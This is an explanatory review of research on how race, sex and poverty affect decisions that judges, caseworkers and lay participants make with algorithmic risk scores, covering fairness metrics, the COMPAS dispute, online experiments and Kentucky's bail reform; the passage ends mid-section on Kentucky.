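# How race, sex and other sensitive attributes affect decisions that people make with algorithmic advice

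## How a person and an algorithm decide together, and where a sensitive attribute enters

Courts, hospitals and welfare agencies increasingly give their staff an algorithm's advice but leave the decision to them. A judge at a bail hearing sees an estimate of how likely the defendant is to reoffend before trial, a radiologist sees a suggested reading of a mammogram, and a caseworker who takes a call about a neglected child sees a number that summarizes the family's records. Each then makes a *joint decision*, which is a choice made by a person who has seen an algorithm's output and is free to disregard it.

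The advice takes two forms. A *score* estimates how likely an outcome is and contains no instruction. A *recommendation* names an action, such as release or detention, and usually comes from applying a cut-off to a score. A person who decides against a recommendation *overrides* it. The algorithm behind either form is often simple. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) report that most risk tools now in use appear to rely on older statistical methods that weight a few items, such as age and criminal record. They found only one criminal-justice body, a parole board in Pennsylvania, that used a more advanced machine-learning model.

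A *sensitive attribute* is a characteristic, such as race, sex, age, nationality, disability or poverty, for which unequal treatment is legally or morally suspect. Much of the public argument has been about whether the algorithms treat groups differently, but a judge decides whether to jail a defendant and may pass on an algorithm's bias, correct it, or add another.

### Three systems

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways of deciding the same cases: the human alone, the algorithm alone, and the human with the algorithm. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi make much the same distinction and insist that an answer about one system does not settle the others. A tool may predict well and still do no better than judges. It may outperform judges when it decides alone and still fail to improve their decisions when they have its advice.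 Even a very accurate recommendation changes little if judges routinely ignore it.

The same goes for fairness, although researchers typically study an algorithm's fairness as if its output took effect directly, as Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess (2021) point out in *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions*. Suppose a bail tool recommends release for 60 of 100 defendants in group A and 60 of 100 in group B. Anyone who audits the tool will find no gap. The judge detains everyone the tool would detain, but follows 90% of the release recommendations in group A and 75% in group B. The judge therefore releases 54 defendants in group A and 45 in group B. The joint decision has a *disparity*, a difference between groups in the rate of a decision, of 9 percentage points, which comes entirely from how the judge responds to the tool's recommendations.

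To tell whether the tool did any harm, we also need the judge's release rates without it. If the judge alone would have released 55% of one group and 40% of the other, the advice cut the gap from 15 points to 9. If the judge alone would have released 52% and 50%, the advice widened the gap from 2 points to 9, but an audit of the tool would give the same result in both cases.

Overrides can also shrink a gap between groups. Suppose a child-protection tool flags 60 of 100 families in group A for investigation and 40 of 100 in group B, and the agency investigates only flagged families. Workers cancel one flag in three in group A and one in eight in group B. The agency then investigates 40 families in group A and 35 in group B, so the gap falls from 20 points to 5. If workers had instead cancelled one flag in four in both groups, the agency would have investigated 45 and 30 families, and 15 of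 the 20 points would have remained.

The judge and the caseworkers both show *unequal reliance*, meaning that they follow the same kind of advice more for one group than for the other. This unequal reliance created a gap between the groups at the bail hearing but nearly closed one in the child-protection office, so its presence alone doesn't show whether the person made the decisions fairer.

### Where the attribute gets in

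A sensitive attribute can affect the joint decision before the person sees a score. Someone has to choose what the algorithm predicts, and the outcome they care about is often not recorded. For example, courts care about crime but have records of arrests, and hospitals care about medical need but have records of spending. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) calls the resulting systematic error *label bias* and works through a case where it reverses a prediction.

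Two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. Police there catch a larger share of offences, so that person has probably committed fewer. If the neighbourhood itself has little influence on crime, that person is also less likely to offend again. An algorithm trained on arrests nevertheless gives them a higher score, because they are more likely to be arrested again. Adding the neighbourhood to the data therefore makes the algorithm better at predicting arrests but worse at predicting crime. Some fieldwork supports this mechanism. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite research in Seattle, where the concentration of police led to higher arrest rates for Black people delivering drugs than for white people doing the same. It is harder to say how often neighbourhood data has this effect in practice. Their test used 25,918 real felony arrests from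 a US county but simulated the offending, since nobody has a full record of crimes, and the result depends on how strongly neighbourhood and offending are assumed to be related.

Neighbourhood is also a *proxy*, a piece of data that contains information about a sensitive attribute without recording it directly. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give postcode and age as examples. Risk tools in criminal courts do not use race as an input, but they usually use age, and Black defendants in US data tend to be younger than white ones. Deleting the race column therefore leaves some information about race in the data, and Gillis and colleagues show that deleting it can even widen the gap between groups in the person's final decisions.

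The rest of a sensitive attribute's influence comes through the person. A judge or loan officer already has beliefs about groups, and may overestimate a difference between them or see one that doesn't exist. Gillis and colleagues model this person as starting with a belief and revising it in light of the algorithm's prediction. In their model, the prediction can change a mistaken belief about how the groups differ only if it carries information about that difference.

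The person also sees more than the algorithm does. In Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's notation, the algorithm predicts f(X), where X is the recorded data, and the judge predicts g(X, U, ε). U is relevant information that nobody entered into the system, such as an expression of remorse or a gang tattoo, and ε is noise, such as the defendant's demeanour or the judge's own fatigue. Access to U is the best reason to keep a person in the decision, although the influence of ε is a good reason not to. In a courtroom, U and ε are hard to tell apart. The judge sees the defendant's race and sex even if the tool's designers left them out, and may read remorse differently depending on who shows it. The judge also has aims that no risk score covers, such as deterrence and retribution.

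### Trusting the advice too much or too little

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow automated advice even when other available information shows it to be wrong. Agreeing with a wrong recommendation isn't enough to show this bias, because the person might have made the same mistake unaided. To avoid this problem, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, adopts an older proposal to count only the cases where someone first judged correctly and then switched to match the wrong advice.

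The effect can be very large. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with what they believed was a new AI product. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust. Of the next 40, twelve were wrong. On those twelve, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers, even though they were looking at images that contradicted the advice. The product was simulated, so the figures show how doctors respond to supposed AI advice, not how any hospital's system performs.

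Better tools may not reduce these errors. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) cites a review by Lyell and Coiera that found more of them when the automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. This is a concern when a tool works well for most people and badly for a small group, because staff who have learned to trust it on the majority have little reason to check its advice on the minority.

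The opposite failing is *algorithm aversion*, which Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey described in 2015: people who have seen an algorithm err avoid it, even where it would have done better than they do. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of work on human-AI teams, calls automation bias often the more dangerous of the two, since a reviewer who defers to a biased hiring tool may amplify the bias they were meant to catch. *What is Human in Judgment?* counts aversion as equally harmful in practice. Which failing leads to larger disparities depends on whether the person or the algorithm is more biased. Someone who defers completely reproduces the algorithm's decisions, including its disparities, while someone who distrusts it completely decides as they would have alone. Most people fall somewhere in between, and researchers can measure how much an algorithm's score changes their decisions.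 Unequal reliance arises when a judge defers to the algorithm for one group and distrusts it for another.

### Three ways to measure a disparity

A claim that a decision treats two groups equally must specify which rate is equal. *Equal decision rates* means that the same share of each group gets the decision, for instance detention. *Equal error rates* means that mistakes are equally common in both groups. The *false positive rate* is the share of people treated as risky among those who would not have had the bad outcome, and the *false negative rate* is the share treated as safe among those who would have had it. *Calibration* means that scores match how often the outcome occurs within each group, so about 30% of the people in each group with a score of 30% should turn out to have the outcome.

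The table gives invented figures for a tool with only two scores, 70% and 20%, and a court that detains everyone who scores 70%. The *base rate* is the share of a group that would reoffend if released.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 100 | 100 |
| Would reoffend if released (base rate) | 50 | 30 |
| Score of 70% | 60 | 20 |
| of these, would reoffend | 42 (70%) | 14 (70%) |
| Score of 20% | 40 | 80 |
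| of these, would reoffend | 8 (20%) | 16 (20%) |
| Detention rate | 60% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 18 of 50 (36%) | 6 of 70 (9%) |
| False negative rate | 8 of 50 (16%) | 16 of 30 (53%) |

The tool is perfectly calibrated, so a score of 70% means the same risk in both groups. Yet among defendants who would not go on to offend, those in group A are about four times as likely to be jailed as those in group B. The court also releases most of the group B defendants who would go on to offend.

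No tinkering with the tool removes the conflict. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived an equation that ties the quantities together for any yes-or-no classification:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, p is the base rate, and PPV, the *positive predictive value*, is the share of people with a high-risk label who reoffend. With only two scores, calibration makes the PPV equal across groups, but with more scores either condition can hold without the other. For group A the right-hand side is 1 × 0.43 × 0.84, or 36%, and for group B it is 0.43 × 0.43 × 0.47, or 9%. If the groups have the same PPV but different base rates, they cannot have both the same FPR and the same FNR.

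Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a version for scores with any number of values. They require that scores be calibrated within each group, that people who will reoffend have the same average score in both groups, and that people who will not reoffend do too. These conditions can all hold only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect. The theorem applies whether a computer produces the scores or a panel of judges estimates risk by hand, so involving a person in the decision does not remove the trade-off.

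### COMPAS in Broward County

These results came out of a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. Broward County, Florida, used it mainly for decisions about release before trial. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained the county's scores through a public records request and matched them to later arrests. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* covers 7,214 people and counts every score above 4 as a prediction of reoffending. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants had scored above 4. Among those who did reoffend, 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants had scored 4 or lower.

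Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high score was about equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova confirmed this and found that the scores were also roughly calibrated by race. She showed that when a high score is equally reliable for two groups with different base rates, here 51% and 39%, their error rates must differ. Some critics had objected that ProPublica set the cut-off too low, but she found the imbalance at a higher cut-off too.

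The data also contained a mistake that most researchers who used them missed. In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, Barenstein (2019) found that ProPublica had dropped people with less than two years of follow-up only if they had not reoffended, so the data included 998 too many reoffenders. Removing them lowers the base rates and the predictive values but leaves the racial gap in errors almost unchanged.

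| | Black, ProPublica | White, ProPublica | Black, Barenstein | White, Barenstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 39% | 43% | 30% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% | 55% | 49% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% | 28% | 49% |

Northpointe's and ProPublica's calculations were both roughly correct. Northpointe took the perspective of a judge who wants to know how far to trust a high score, while ProPublica took that of a defendant whom the tool had wrongly classified as a future criminal.

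Sex raised a different problem, which drew less attention. ProPublica estimated that 61% of men with a high-risk rating reoffended within two years, but only 48% of women with the same rating did. A judge who assumed the rating meant the same for both sexes would therefore overestimate the risk that women would reoffend. Knowing the figures, a judge could adjust for the difference. Northpointe sold a separate version of the tool for women, but Broward County did not use it.

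The disputed error rates measure the labels the algorithm gave defendants, not the orders judges made. Barenstein notes that it is unclear how much judges relied on the scores when setting bail.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

All of these rates are hard to check on real decisions because the decision determines whose outcomes are observed. For example, a court learns whether a defendant reoffends on release only if the judge releases him. This is called the problem of *selective labels*, after *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017).

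D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls meeting this problem at a company that made very small loans. When loan officers approved someone the algorithm would have refused, the company could check the algorithm's advice against whether the borrower repaid. But when officers refused someone the algorithm would have approved, there was no loan and so no repayment to check. These missing outcomes are the ones needed to judge overrides. In the bail example above, the judge detained 6 people in group A and 15 in group B whom the tool would have released. The judge may have been right that all 21 were dangerous, but court records can't confirm this because none of them was released.

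A randomised experiment solves part of this problem. Ben-Michael and colleagues show that if the judge receives advice on a random selection of cases, researchers can work out how the advice changed both kinds of error, though not the total number of errors in either arm. Suppose each arm has 1,000 defendants. Without advice, the judge detains 300, and 140 of those released reoffend. With advice, the judge detains 320, and 125 of those released reoffend. Because assignment was random, each arm has about the same number of would-be reoffenders, so if the judge released 15 fewer of them with advice, the judge also detained about 15 more. Detentions rose by 20, so the other 5 must be people who would not have reoffended. The same calculation works within each racial group. For the algorithm deciding alone, the method gives only a range, which widens with the number of people whom the judge detained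 and the algorithm would have released.

Without an experiment, *The Selective Labels Problem* uses the fact that some judges release many more defendants than others. The lenient judges' cases reveal outcomes that would have gone unobserved if a strict judge had detained the defendant. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) warns that unobserved outcomes are a problem beyond criminal justice, in any decision that screens people in or out.

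### When a disparity is unjustified

Fairness, as Chouldechova puts it, is a social and ethical concept, so a statistical gap between groups is not enough to show unfairness. *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* (2022), a paper in moral philosophy, defines unfairness as prima facie wrongful discrimination. Under this definition, someone who finds a gap still has to argue that it wrongs somebody.

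Philosophers disagree about which gaps between groups are unfair. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues against using equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness at all. The invented table shows why that view is appealing. Everyone with a score of 70% has the same risk and gets the same treatment, and group A has a higher false positive rate because more of its members have that score. The paper also notes that base rates differ far more between men and women than between races, so anyone who demands equal false positive rates by race has to say what they want done about sex. The argument is weakest, at least for criminal courts, in its reliance on base rates. If these count arrests, and police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, then a score calibrated to arrests will reflect that difference in policing, as will any error rates calculated from it.

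The choice of fairness measure also depends on the purpose of the decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that equal false negative rates may matter most for a screening test that leads to a second look, equal false positive rates for detention, and calibration for a clinical score that a doctor compares with a single threshold. Chouldechova notes that a high score sometimes brings help instead of a penalty, as when probation officers use it to decide who gets support. A group with more false positives then gets more support.

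A true difference between groups does not necessarily justify treating them differently. Gillis and colleagues observe that an institution may want to keep the gap in its decisions small because the difference may reflect past discrimination or something the data omit, or because the law requires it. But a smaller gap can also be the worse result. In the child-protection example, the workers reduced a gap of 20 points to 5 by cancelling 20 flags in group A and 5 in group B. If the tool flagged group A's families because they were poor and the state therefore held more records on them, the workers corrected an injustice. If those flags pointed to real danger, the workers left more of group A's children in danger. The agency could find out only by learning what happened in the 25 homes it decided not to visit.

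## Lay people judging defendants with a risk score

Researchers can estimate how a risk score affects people's judgments of defendants by giving the same case files to two groups and showing the score to only one. This approximates a comparison that courts cannot make, in which the same judge sees the same defendant once with the score and once without. Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, used this method in June 2018 with 554 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

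Green and Chen first built a risk tool from US Justice Department records of felony defendants arrested between 1990 and 2009. They kept the 47,141 Black and white defendants whom courts had released before trial, since only those records show outcomes after release. About 30% had missed a court date or been arrested again, either of which Green and Chen counted as a violation. The tool estimated the chance of a violation from five items: age, type of offence, past arrests, past convictions and earlier failures to appear. Like most such tools, it did not use race or sex.

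The tool was well calibrated and had an *AUC* (area under the curve) of 0.67. This means that if we pick at random one defendant who committed a violation and one who did not, the tool gives the first a higher score about 67% of the time. Guessing would give 50% and a perfect tool 100%. COMPAS and other tools used in American courts have similar AUCs.

Each participant read short profiles of 25 defendants from a pool of 500 and estimated each one's chance of a violation, in steps of 10 percentage points. The profiles contained the tool's five items and also the defendant's race and sex, because a judge would see both. A random 304 participants saw the tool's score as well, and the other 250 did not. Everyone earned $2 plus up to $2 for accuracy, according to this rule:

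reward = 1 − (prediction − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. Under this rule, people get the highest expected reward by reporting the risk they actually believe. For example, someone who believes the risk is 30% can expect a reward of 0.79 for answering 30%, but only 0.70 for answering 0%.

### Influence by race

Because both groups judged the same defendants, Green and Chen could calculate how far the score moved people's estimates of each one:

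I = (t − c)/(r − c)

Here c is the average estimate from people who did not see the score, t is the average from people who did, and r is the score. Suppose people without the score put a defendant's risk at 40%, the score is 60%, and people who see it answer 50%. The influence is then (50 − 40)/(60 − 40), or 0.5, because their answer is halfway between the unaided estimate and the score. An influence of 0 means people ignored the score, and 1 means they adopted it. Green and Chen left out 112 defendants for whom the score was within 5 points of the unaided estimate, because dividing by such a small difference gives erratic results.

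The score's average influence was 0.61. When the score was lower than the participant's unaided estimate, its influence was almost the same for both races (0.61 and 0.60). When the score was higher, its influence was 25.9% higher for Black defendants than for white defendants (0.68 and 0.54, p = 0.02). In the example above, those values would raise the estimate from 40% to 53.6% for a Black defendant and to 50.8% for a white one. Green and Chen call this kind of unequal reliance "disparate interactions".

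The effect was small in percentage points. When the score was higher than the unaided estimate, the gap averaged only 11 points, and the score raised estimates by 7.5 points for Black defendants and 6.3 points for white defendants. This 1.2-point difference is not statistically significant when each defendant counts once (p = 0.076). It is significant when each prediction counts separately (p = 0.003), but this overstates the evidence because predictions about the same defendant are not independent.

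Green and Chen also compared each estimate with the score. Participants matched the score 40.8% of the time for both races. They went above it 36.4% more often for Black defendants than for white defendants (30.0% of predictions compared with 22.0%). They went below it in 29.2% of predictions about Black defendants and 37.2% of those about white defendants.

After Green and Chen accounted for the other details of the case, the defendant's race still predicted how strongly an alarming score influenced participants, but not whether they departed from the score. Participants tended to rate risk higher than the score did for defendants who were young, faced a violent charge, had a long record or had missed court before. The tool had already taken these factors into account, so participants were counting them twice. Black defendants in the data had more past arrests, convictions and missed court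 dates on average, so someone could make this mistake without thinking about race and still overestimate Black defendants' risk more often.

The score still had benefits even though people relied on it unequally. The table counts any estimate above 50% as a prediction that the defendant would commit a violation.

| | False positive rate | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| People without the score | 17.7% | 0.756 |
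| People with the score | 14.8% | 0.786 |
| The tool alone | 10.1% | 0.807 |

Seeing the risk score moved participants' false positive rate about 39% of the way from the unaided rate to the tool's lower rate, for both Black and white defendants. The score therefore helped Black defendants too, but their false positive rate was higher to begin with. It remained higher with the score, at 18.3% compared with 9.0% for white defendants. The tool alone also had a higher false positive rate for Black defendants.

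The participants could not tell when to disregard the risk score, though courts often defend these tools on the grounds that judges can. Each participant saw a different set of defendants, so the score was more accurate for some participants than for others, but their ratings of its accuracy were unrelated to how accurate it had been. They judged its fairness no better, and those who were more confident in their own predictions did worse. Of the 156 who described their method, the ten who followed the score did best and the nine who ignored it did worst.

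### Other ways of showing the score

Green and Chen, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, tested whether a different presentation would help. In March 2019 they gave 1,156 participants 40 defendants each, from a new pool of 300. One group worked without the score. The others saw it in one of five ways:

- as a plain number;
- as an answer already filled in, which they could change;
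- after recording an estimate of their own, which they could then revise;
- with a list of the items that had pushed it up or down;
- as a plain number, followed after each prediction by what the defendant had actually done.

Unequal reliance appeared in all five. With the plain number, the influence of a higher score was 0.50 for Black defendants and 0.12 for white defendants. This repeated the pattern from the earlier experiment, but the gap of 0.38 is nearly three times the earlier gap of 0.14, so its size remains very uncertain. With the list of reasons, the gap in influence was not statistically significant, but participants still went above the score more for Black defendants than for white defendants.

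Asking people for their own estimate first worked best, giving the most accurate predictions and cutting the influence gap to 0.07. Part of that drop may come from how influence was measured. For this group, Green and Chen calculated it from each person's own first estimate, so the measure misses any bias already in that estimate. The racial gap in departures from the score, which avoids this problem, also fell, from 2.3 points to 0.6.

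Telling people the outcomes reduced their accuracy to about the level of people with no score and increased the racial gap in departures to 4.1 points. After learning whether the first defendant had committed a violation, many began to answer close to 0% or 100%.

Participants showed little predictive skill on average, with or without the score. About 32% of the defendants in this pool had committed a violation, so someone who answered 30% every time would have earned an average reward of about 0.78. People without the score earned an average of 0.750, and people shown the score as a plain number earned 0.774.

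### From estimating risk to deciding on detention

Participants in these experiments made predictions, but a judge has to decide whether a given risk justifies jail. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2021) asked whether a score also changes that decision. If people detain a defendant more often after seeing a score, they may think the defendant is more dangerous, or they may have become less willing to accept the same risk.

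To separate these explanations, researchers need to know both what people decide and how much risk they perceive. But asking someone to estimate the risk draws attention to it and could change their decision. Green and Chen therefore had about a quarter of the 1,040 participants in the bail part of their experiment estimate risk, while the rest chose between release and detention. In each group, some people saw the score and others did not. Green and Chen used the average estimate for each defendant as a substitute for the risk that the deciders perceived. This is reasonable, but it assumes that people who only decide see risk the same way as people who only estimate it.

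Participants' decisions depended more strongly on perceived risk when they saw the score. Each additional 10 percentage points of perceived risk multiplied the odds of detention by 1.82 without the score and by 2.39 with it. Seeing the score lowered the chance of detention by 6.3 percentage points for a defendant with a perceived risk of 30%, and raised it by 8.7 points for one with a perceived risk of 60%. Participants perceived Black defendants as riskier on average, so a stronger response to risk tends to widen the racial gap in detention.

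Detention nonetheless fell for both groups, from 47.7% to 45.5% for Black defendants and from 38.7% to 35.9% for white defendants. Green and Chen report that the overall gap grew from 8.8 to 10.4 percentage points, though the averages above imply a smaller rise, from 9.0 to 9.6.

They then used a simulation to isolate the effect of the change in how people weighed risk. This change lowered detention by 3.0 points for Black defendants and 4.9 for white ones, so the gap between them was 7.5 points instead of the 5.6 it would have been if the score had changed only people's estimates of risk. Someone who cares mainly about keeping Black defendants out of jail could welcome that result, but someone who cares about equal treatment would object to the wider gap.

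The participants did not seem to notice the change. Those who had seen the score while making decisions expressed less support for basing decisions on risk than those who had not.

The effect also depends on the task. Another 1,100 people considered applications for government home-improvement loans, which are meant for people who can't get affordable loans from banks. The score lowered the average perceived risk of default from 38.5% to 24.3%, which should have led to many more approvals. But participants rejected about as many applicants with the score (23.1%) as without it (22.1%), because the score also made them less willing to accept any given risk. The loan data did not include race, so this part of the experiment can't show whether the score affected racial groups differently.

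### Explanations that name gender or a proxy for it

If people can see why an algorithm made a prediction, they might notice a bias and correct for it. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* with 350 participants in the United States, who predicted whether applicants would repay a small loan on time.

The researchers took real loan records and assigned each applicant an invented gender so that women had repaid on time less often than men. For some participants, they replaced gender in the profile with an invented university. Some of these were women's colleges, so the university served as a proxy for gender. They trained models on this data. In each set of ten applicants, the model predicted on-time repayment for three of the five men and two of the five women. The women's rate was 67% of the men's. American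 anti-discrimination guidelines treat a ratio below 80% as evidence of adverse impact.

Everyone saw the model's predictions, and some also saw a bar chart of how much each item, including gender or university, had pushed a prediction up or down. After participants had judged ten applicants, the researchers told them that the model had failed the 80% test. Some of those who saw universities also learned which ones had mostly female students. Everyone then judged ten more applicants.

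In the first round, the charts made decisions less equal. Acceptance of women fell by 13 points when the charts showed gender and by 7 points when they showed the university, with no significant change for men. Participants who saw gender in the chart noticed the problem and rated the model's fairness 0.9 points lower on a five-point scale, but they still followed its bias more closely. Participants who saw the university did not notice the problem. Some wrote that an applicant from a women's college had not gone to a good college, so the chart seems to have given them a reason to accept the prediction. Goyal and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on rental housing in which explanations also led to less fair decisions, even after participants had stopped seeing the AI's advice.

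The warnings mostly undid this damage. Among people whose charts showed the university, learning about the model's bias raised the ratio of women's acceptance to men's by 0.10. Learning about the women's colleges as well raised it by 0.16. Among those whose charts showed gender, the ratio rose by 0.09, but this was not significant after correcting for the number of tests. Without charts, the warnings had no significant effect on the ratio. People who had both a chart and a warning were no fairer than people who had neither. One participant who knew about the bias wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

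Goyal and colleagues counted a neutral answer as agreement with the model, so participants who doubted a prediction but did not reverse it were counted as following it. Every participant judged applicants with the model's help, so the experiment can show that people were fairer than the model alone, but not whether they would have been fairer without it. People who followed the model more closely became slightly more accurate but less fair by the standard of equal acceptance rates. Someone who judges fairness by calibration might not agree that they became less fair, because the researchers had arranged the data so that women repaid on time less often.

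### Displaying the AI's possible bias

Participants who saw the bar charts had to work out for themselves that the model was biased. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, instead used a chart that showed how strongly the AI favoured one ethnic group and how much each item in the profile contributed.

The participants were 48 people without legal training, divided equally among Black men, Black women, white men and white women. Each participant decided whether to grant parole under three conditions, in varying order: alone, with an AI's recommendation, and with a recommendation plus the bias chart. The profiles came from the COMPAS data for Broward County, but the researchers copied each criminal history across both races and sexes so that no group had a worse record than another. They also added face photographs.

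The study used no real AI. The researchers balanced the recommendations so that "grant" and "deny" came up equally often within each group, and also among both people who had reoffended and people who had not. The advice was therefore right exactly half the time. A random-number generator produced the bias charts, so they didn't describe any actual model and couldn't help anyone decide which recommendations to reject.

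Daish and colleagues measured the absolute difference between each participant's results for Black and white candidates. These gaps and the gaps between men and women shrank from one condition to the next, and most of the reductions were statistically significant. The researchers conclude that the charts made decisions fairer.

A simpler explanation is that chance produces smaller racial gaps when people make more decisions, and participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with recommendations and 32 with the charts. When they decided alone, they saw only four Black and four white candidates. A single decision then changes someone's accuracy for one race by 25 percentage points, so even an unbiased person will usually show a large gap. The table compares the average racial gaps in the study with those that chance alone would produce.

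| | Alone | With recommendation | With recommendation and chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per participant | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Gap in accuracy, measured | 26.6 points | 16.7 points | 11.1 points |
| Gap for an unbiased person who is right 60% of the time | 27 points | 19 points | 14 points |
| Gap in share denied parole, measured | 27.1 points | 18.8 points | 14.4 points |
| Gap for someone who decides by tossing a coin | 27 points | 20 points | 14 points |

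The measured gaps fall about as fast as chance predicts. Daish and colleagues say a simulation they ran before the study showed no significant effect from the different numbers of decisions, but they give no figures from it. The gap between the sexes also shrank about as much as the racial gap, although the charts covered only ethnic bias. Chance would produce this pattern, but it would be odd if the charts had caused the change. An average that kept track of which group each person favoured would have avoided the problem, because random gaps in opposite directions would cancel out. Daish and colleagues used absolute gaps because real biases in opposite directions would cancel out too.

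Their other main result has a similar weakness. The share of parole denials that were correct, averaged over participants, rose from 45% without the charts to 63% with them, while overall accuracy stayed at about 60%. But half the candidates had reoffended, so participants who were right about 60% of the time must have been right in more than half of all their denials combined. The 45% average probably reflects participants who denied parole only a few times and happened to be wrong.

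The study therefore gives little reason to think that displays of bias make people fairer. Participants rated the system as clearly harder to use with the charts, scoring its ease of use at 65 out of 100, compared with 73 with recommendations alone. The charts also made no significant difference to how often people agreed with the AI.

### Online participants and judges

None of these participants was a judge, and Green and Chen accept that this limits what can be concluded from their results. Judges have more experience of predicting risk and usually know more about the tool. They may also pay less attention to the tool's advice, because experts tend to take less advice. In a survey that Green and Chen cite, fewer than 10% of judges thought that a statistical tool could predict risk better than they could. The stakes also differ, since the worst possible prediction in the 2018 experiment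 cost a participant eight cents.

Green and Chen suggest that unequal reliance on risk scores may be stronger in court than in their experiments, because a judge sees the defendant's face and name, while their participants read the word "black" or "white" in a profile. They also cite research in which judges showed many of the same biases as lay people, and studies of real courts where risk scores widened racial gaps.

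Green and Chen describe a study in which 340 judges sentenced imaginary defendants. Seeing a risk score made the judges more likely to jail a poor defendant and less likely to jail a better-off one. This suggests that legal training does not prevent a score from widening a gap between poor and better-off defendants, though the study can't show whether the score changed the judges' estimates of risk or how much risk they would accept.

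The experiments are less useful for deciding whether judges should depart from a score, because judges often have relevant information that the tool lacks. In Green and Chen's bail experiments, the only information participants had that the tool lacked was the defendant's race and sex.

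## Judges given risk scores in Kentucky and Virginia

Kentucky and Virginia each adopted a statewide policy that recommended lenient treatment for defendants whose risk scores were low enough, but left the decision to the judge. Researchers have used the states' court records to study how judges responded when they had information about defendants that the tool lacked. Neither state randomized which cases received a recommendation, whereas a later trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, randomized which cases received a risk score. Every estimate of the recommendations' effect in Kentucky and Virginia therefore depends on a comparison with cases to which the policy did not apply.

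### Kentucky's checklist and the 2011 rule

Within 24 hours of a jail booking in Kentucky, a court employee interviews the defendant, calculates a risk score and phones a judge. The judge takes a few minutes to decide whether to set *money bail*, a sum the defendant must post to leave jail before trial. Keith White, for example, could not pay bail of $7,500 after an arrest in 2018 and spent 83 days in jail (McKay 2025, *Who decides?*).

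From March 2011 to June 2013, the score came from a checklist of twelve yes-or-no questions, worth up to 24 points in total.

| Points | Item |
|---|---|
| 7 | Another case already pending |
| 3 | Past conviction for escape |
| 2 each | No verified local address for the past year; missed court date in a felony or misdemeanour case; past misdemeanour conviction; history of drug or alcohol abuse |
| 1 each | No verified means of support; current charge is a serious felony; missed court date in a criminal traffic case; past felony conviction; past violent conviction; on probation or parole for a felony |

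A score of 0 to 5 points counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. The judge heard only the level, not the score. A defendant with a pending case, a past misdemeanour, a history of drug abuse and no verified address scored 13 and was rated moderate risk. A defendant who also had no verified means of support scored 14 and was rated high risk. The score did not use race, but the questions about address and support made it partly a measure of poverty.

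From 8 June 2011, Kentucky's House Bill 463 recommended that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) calls this "lenient bail". The law made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a reason as brief as "flight risk".

The legislature was asking for a large change. About 90% of cases fell below the high-risk cut-off, but judges had been granting lenient bail in only 32%. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, calculates that a cut-off of 4 points instead of 14 would have matched what judges were already doing. The cut-off of 14 was a policy choice that the risk scores did not require.

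Judges mostly kept overriding the recommendations. Stevenson and Doleac (2018), in a brief for the American Constitution Society, report that the median judge granted release without money bail to only 37% of low- and moderate-risk defendants. Some judges did so for more than 70% and others almost never. The share of these defendants released before trial rose from 63% to 67%, but within a couple of years the release rate had fallen below its original level. The rise was probably small partly because many defendants had already been paying their bail, so lenient bail saved them money but did not change whether they were released.

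### The racial gap in Kentucky

Albright (2024) examined race in an earlier draft of the same paper but left these results out of the 2025 version. About 84% of the cases involved white defendants and 16% Black defendants. Black defendants had an average score of 6.4, compared with 5.3 for white defendants, mostly because they had more missed court dates, felony convictions and violent convictions on record.

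Before the reform, judges granted lenient bail to 31.2% of white defendants and 29.8% of Black defendants, a gap of 1.4 percentage points. If judges had granted lenient bail whenever it was recommended and set money bail for everyone else, the difference in scores would have produced a gap of 3.3 points. The actual gap after the reform was 9.3 points, so most of it came from how judges responded to the recommendations.

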